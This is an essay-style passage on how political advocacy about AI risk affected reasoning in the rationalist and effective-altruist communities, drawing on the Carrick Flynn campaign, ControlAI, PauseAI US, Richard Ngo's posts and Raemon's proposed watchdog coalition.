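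In the 2025 thread *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, one commenter doubted that honest lobbying would work. The commenter argued that LessWrong expects people to say what is true even when saying it does social harm, while politics requires some deception, or at least silence about inconvenient evidence. The commenter concluded that advocates should read the forum but never comment under their real names.

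### Whether candour works

Someone replied by quoting MIRI's communications plan, which was based on the opposite view. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares argues that listeners react very differently to the same concern depending on whether the speaker seems ashamed of it, because people are good at picking up social cues. He suspects that many people mistake their own discomfort at saying something unusual for evidence that listeners would react badly.

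ControlAI's results with British lawmakers support him on the second point. But a frank speaker can still mislead by sounding too sure. One reader agreed that advocates shouldn't seem ashamed of their beliefs, but thought it a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the audience doesn't find it so. An advocate who sounds certain in every meeting may also become more certain than the evidence justifies. Candour may well get lawmakers to listen, but that doesn't show that an advocate's judgement stays sound after years of advocacy.

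The commenter who thought honesty and politics conflict also suggested that rationalists had been avoiding awkward subjects for years. The public can easily understand a demand to stop building superintelligence, but it is much harder to explain whose values a superintelligence should serve and how to make the leading developers respect the answer. The commenter suspected that people had emphasised stopping development because it was easier to campaign on, and had come to overrate its importance. Someone replied that if nobody can solve alignment in time, the question of whose values to use hardly matters yet, and the commenter conceded that this might be true. If the suspicion is right, politics could distort a community's thinking without anyone saying anything false.

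Nobody has done a proper test, which would compare how well the same people reasoned before and after they took up political work. The evidence is a few episodes, mostly described by people who took part, and members are more likely to write about a quarrel than about a meeting that went well. The episodes can show how political work affects a discussion but not how often it does.

### Carrick Flynn's campaign

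Carrick Flynn, who had written about export controls at CSET, sought the Democratic nomination for a new congressional district in Oregon in 2022 and campaigned on preventing pandemics. That February, *The best $5,800 I’ve ever donated (to pandemic prevention)* (ASB, 2022) urged effective altruists to give him the legal maximum. ASB led Open Philanthropy's grant-making on pandemics but wrote in a personal capacity, as a close friend of Flynn's.

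ASB guessed that raising $1 million quickly would free 250 hours of the candidate's time and increase his chance of winning by at least two percentage points. At that rate, a donation was worthwhile if a victory would do more good than $50 million in donations. Several well-known people, including Luke Muehlhauser, replied that they had given $5,800.

The most popular comment advised people to think twice before posting about the race, because local newspapers might pick up anything they wrote. Habryka disliked seeing this warning alongside such lavish praise. He thought community leaders would punish anyone who criticised Flynn, so readers would see only the favourable evidence. He also complained that the post put Flynn's hard childhood, which might appeal to voters, next to real evidence about his work, as if both should persuade the reader.

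Some of this was resolved quickly. The person who gave the warning explained that he wasn't asking anyone to hide disagreement, and Habryka accepted that he had read too much into it. Habryka had also doubted a claim that Flynn had potentially saved thousands of lives by removing an obstacle to a vaccination programme in India. He and ASB went through the background documents together and agreed that there was enough support for the claim.

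Flynn lost in May by about 38 percent to 19. Stein-Perlman's *Choosing causes re Flynn for Oregon* (2022) estimated that individual effective altruists had given about $900,000. Protect Our Future, a political committee backed by Sam Bankman-Fried, had spent another $11 million. Stein-Perlman had warned in February that Flynn would probably lose, but still thought the donations had been reasonable. He complained that people had followed prominent donors without asking how much difference a dollar would make. He roughly estimated that a dollar had one chance in 500 million of changing the result, a tenth of the chance implied by ASB's numbers. He had also seen poor arguments for Flynn upvoted and good sceptical ones downvoted.

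*Some potential lessons from Carrick’s Congressional bid*, another post written just after the vote, describes a poor argument made by some supporters. A betting market had put Flynn and his main rival, Andrea Salinas, at about 50 percent each, and these supporters concluded that the race would be very close, so even a little help might decide it. But the market would also put each candidate at 50 percent if each were equally likely to win by 20 points, and then a few hundred extra votes would change nothing. The post suggests that most of these people would have seen this in another context.

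The best evidence for Habryka's fear came from a supporter who had given the maximum to Flynn's primary campaign and phoned voters for him. After the vote, the supporter admitted keeping quiet about several worries, partly to keep them out of the press. One worry was a poll in which 26 percent of voters had an unfavourable opinion of Flynn, against 7 percent for Salinas. The supporter had also seen few others raise doubts, and thought they might have a good reason for staying silent. If many people reasoned this way, each would have taken the others' silence as a sign that all was well.

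A former moderator of the effective altruists' forum had argued that people who hadn't written a case against donating probably lacked the time or a good argument. He took self-censorship more seriously after hearing from one person who had held back for fear of angering others. Another defender of the campaign pointed out that few donors to GiveWell's charities understand the evidence behind them either. That is true, but GiveWell's critics needn't worry that a newspaper will use their criticism against a candidate a week before an election.

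The donors also lost goodwill in Oregon because of the campaign. A local Democratic organiser wrote that Protect Our Future had run false advertisements against Salinas, one of which treated a drug company's $250 contribution as if it had financed her campaign. The organiser also counted fewer than ten contributions to Flynn from Oregonians outside his family, and more than 750 to Salinas, and was surprised that Flynn's supporters had paid so little attention to this.

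Some donors did learn from the defeat. Kaufman's *Coming Around to Political Donations* (2026) describes giving to Flynn within days of reading ASB's post, after long talks at home. His main lesson was to find out early whether voters like a candidate, for instance by checking whether the candidate has won an election before. In late 2025 he read a cost-effectiveness analysis of Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress, and met Bores briefly before donating. By June 2026 he had decided to make political donations his main form of giving.

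### A campaign page and a press release

Before ControlAI began briefing lawmakers on extinction risk, it campaigned against deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, voices and videos made with AI. Habryka called the campaign misleading. He argued that its web page exaggerated the problem with cherry-picked statistics and contained no real arguments. He also guessed that ControlAI had acted in bad faith because it cared mainly about slowing AI down.

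Gabriel Alfour replied that the page did make arguments. It warned that anyone could copy a person's voice from a ten-second clip, and that people used deepfakes for fraud and sexual abuse. He said the full case was in a longer report, and asked which statements had overstated the danger. He offered to hear Habryka's argument against regulating deepfakes, but added that he didn't much care about having upset him. He had already accused another critic in the thread of misrepresentations and basic reading errors. A bystander reminded Alfour that the people he was arguing with were his allies.

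Habryka did not identify a false statistic in the exchange, so he did not show that the page was misleading. His guess about motive is better supported, since Alfour had written that ControlAI ran its early campaigns, including the one on deepfakes, to get its funding started. But a group can campaign on a lesser worry to raise money and still describe it accurately. The argument would have gone better if they had started by checking one number from the page.

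An earlier quarrel, over a protest outside OpenAI's offices, did begin with a clear error. OpenAI had changed its usage policy, the rules for its customers, and then taken a contract with the Pentagon. PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, demanded that OpenAI reverse the change. In a press release, the organiser confused the usage policy with OpenAI's charter, its statement of founding principles, and so accused the company of something much more serious.

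By her own account, the organiser was horrified when she noticed. She spent hours correcting the copies she could find, added notes saying the earlier wording was wrong, and told the protesters in their group chat. She kept the demand. One protester, Mikhail Samin, thought she should have done more, and drafted a post that she read as accusing her of deceiving people. He also wanted the effective altruist community to have some way of checking such actions. She replied that PauseAI US wasn't an effective altruist organisation and wouldn't submit to such checks.

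Almost any organisation can make a mistake like this, and she seems to have dealt with it properly. The discussion afterwards supports the 2007 essay better. One commenter said that the researcher Carl Shulman favoured saving a pause for later, when it might do more good. The organiser reasonably answered that people would come to support a pause as they heard more about it, and that nobody can time such a demand precisely. But she also called the argument an excuse and said that most people who made it were apologists for the industry. Once she saw them as opponents, she had less reason to consider whether they were right.

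She accused effective altruists of cowardice towards AI companies, and someone who had worked at OpenAI largely agreed. That person said peer pressure, money and status affect even people who think they are immune. Rationalists and effective altruists who do no political work may therefore face similar temptations, so it would be wrong to blame politics for every lapse.

### Richard Ngo's complaint

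In 2026 Richard Ngo, the researcher who had called the AI safety community structurally power-seeking, wrote that people on LessWrong had been polite when he discussed politics, but that he didn't feel he could make intellectual progress there. He had been trying to discuss politics there since at least 2025, when he argued in *Applying right-wing frames to AGI (geo)politics* that three right-wing positions were severely underrated.

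Ngo compared LessWrong's readers to machine-learning researchers of the 2010s, who might admit in conversation that an AI could one day improve itself, then go back to work as if nothing had changed. He thought the readers similarly admitted that a taboo political claim might be true but didn't think through what would follow. One of his examples was the claim that genes explain racial gaps in IQ scores, for which good evidence is lacking. The comparison assumes that the taboo claims deserve to be taken seriously, but readers who think a claim is probably false have little reason to rethink their worldview because of it.

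Several people told him that taboos weren't the main problem. One said his previous post made vast leaps and treated false claims, such as that elites support Hamas, as common knowledge. Another pointed out that he had only hinted at his most controversial claims, so he had given no evidence anyone could assess. A third noted that the post covered so many sensitive subjects that a reader who agreed with most of it might still vote to disagree.

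Ngo conceded that much of his political thinking was sloppy, and said he was giving up precision to develop ideas faster. He wanted people to "riff" with him, but recognised that this was unrealistic in public on a controversial subject. He was frustrated that nobody had answered his comparison with machine learning. The objections to his post were mostly ones that members would make to a careless post about anything, which suggests that the forum's standards had survived. But people who agree with a taboo claim may keep quiet, so a public thread can't show how much the taboo matters. After another incident later that year, Ngo wrote that such pressure is hardest on younger researchers and those without money of their own.

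Readers did better with a claim they could check. Ngo's 2025 talk *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, which he later regretted giving, included a graph that showed the American economy growing by 55 percent from 2000 to 2022 and the European Union's by 35 percent. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that America's population had grown by about 20 percent and the EU's by 5. If America's population had grown only as fast as the EU's, its economy would have grown by about 36 percent (1.55 ÷ 1.2 × 1.05 ≈ 1.36), so population explains nearly all of the gap. The commenter also said that productivity in America, France and Germany moved closely together, but qualified this when someone else challenged it.

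### How much of LessWrong is about governance

One commenter on Ngo's thread was surprised to see politics there because they thought the forum banned it. Another replied that contests between Republicans and Democrats were still taboo, but people had been free for years to analyse AI policy and even campaigns for particular laws.

Participants in the 2025 thread disagreed about how much such discussion there was. The original poster wrote that LessWrong barely addressed governance. Habryka replied that, by his count, 34 percent of the posts filed under AI were clearly relevant. The original poster looked at the same list and got 12 to 15 percent, or 9 to 13 percent without the post that had started the argument.

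Habryka and the author were counting different things. Habryka included anything that bore on policy, even if it was mainly about something else, such as Zvi Mowshowitz's long news round-ups. The author judged by titles alone and counted four posts, plus one doubtful case. If four posts are 12 percent and five are 15 percent, the list had about 33 posts. Habryka's 34 percent would then be about eleven, so they disagreed over roughly seven posts. Even if the list was a random sample, it is so small that the true share by Habryka's definition could easily be anywhere from 20 to 50 percent.

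Habryka guessed that governance made up 10 to 20 percent of all posts on the site, not just those about AI. At that share, the forum was not ignoring the subject, but it was also far from the takeover that Scott Alexander and the moderators had feared would follow if members relaxed the taboo. We can't tell from his estimate whether the posts were good or whether people who disliked politics had left.

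### A coalition with watchdogs

In December 2025 Raemon, a longtime defender of the no-politics rule, proposed a political coalition (*A high integrity/epistemics political coalition?*, 2025). He wanted to stop the development of dangerous superintelligence, which takes many people acting together, but he wrote that the obvious ways of organising them would ruin what was good about rationalist discussion. He had given money to Flynn in 2022 and felt "kinda skeezy about it", because the reasoning had amounted to backing Flynn for being an effective altruist. He was more comfortable giving $7,000 to Bores, who had already got an AI safety bill through New York's legislature.

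Raemon worried most about alliances in which people agree, often without saying so, to praise one another and keep quiet about one another's faults. Suppose a donor wants to know whether a candidate keeps promises. The people who know best have worked with the candidate, and they may withhold criticism out of loyalty or fear of revenge. The donor then hears only good things and can't tell that anything is missing.

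He wanted some people to act as watchdogs and others to rally donors and voters, since rallying people often takes one-sided thinking. Watchdogs would investigate candidates and share their findings privately while a campaign was keeping its plans quiet, then publish them afterwards. They would work as individuals, because people in an organisation feel pressure to protect its reputation. They would also watch the coalition itself for gradual corruption. Prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, could estimate whether a politician would keep a promise. LessWrong would remain a place for evaluating candidates, without adopting a political programme.

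Raemon wanted to add checks to a network that was already working. He explained in the comments that over the previous year, organisers had persuaded hundreds of people to donate to candidates, mainly by circulating documents and sending private messages to thousands of people.

One reader objected that people can share high standards of reasoning and still want opposite things, and that one party often absorbs movements that are open to both. Another asked who would check the watchdogs' work. Raemon answered that readers would check what the watchdogs published, and that the system only had to be good enough to make larger donations worthwhile. But readers could do this only after the money had been spent. During the campaign, donors would still depend on private reports from people they trusted, as many of Flynn's donors had. A watchdog could reduce the problem by recording a forecast before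 each election and publishing it afterwards, so that donors would at least know whom to believe next time.
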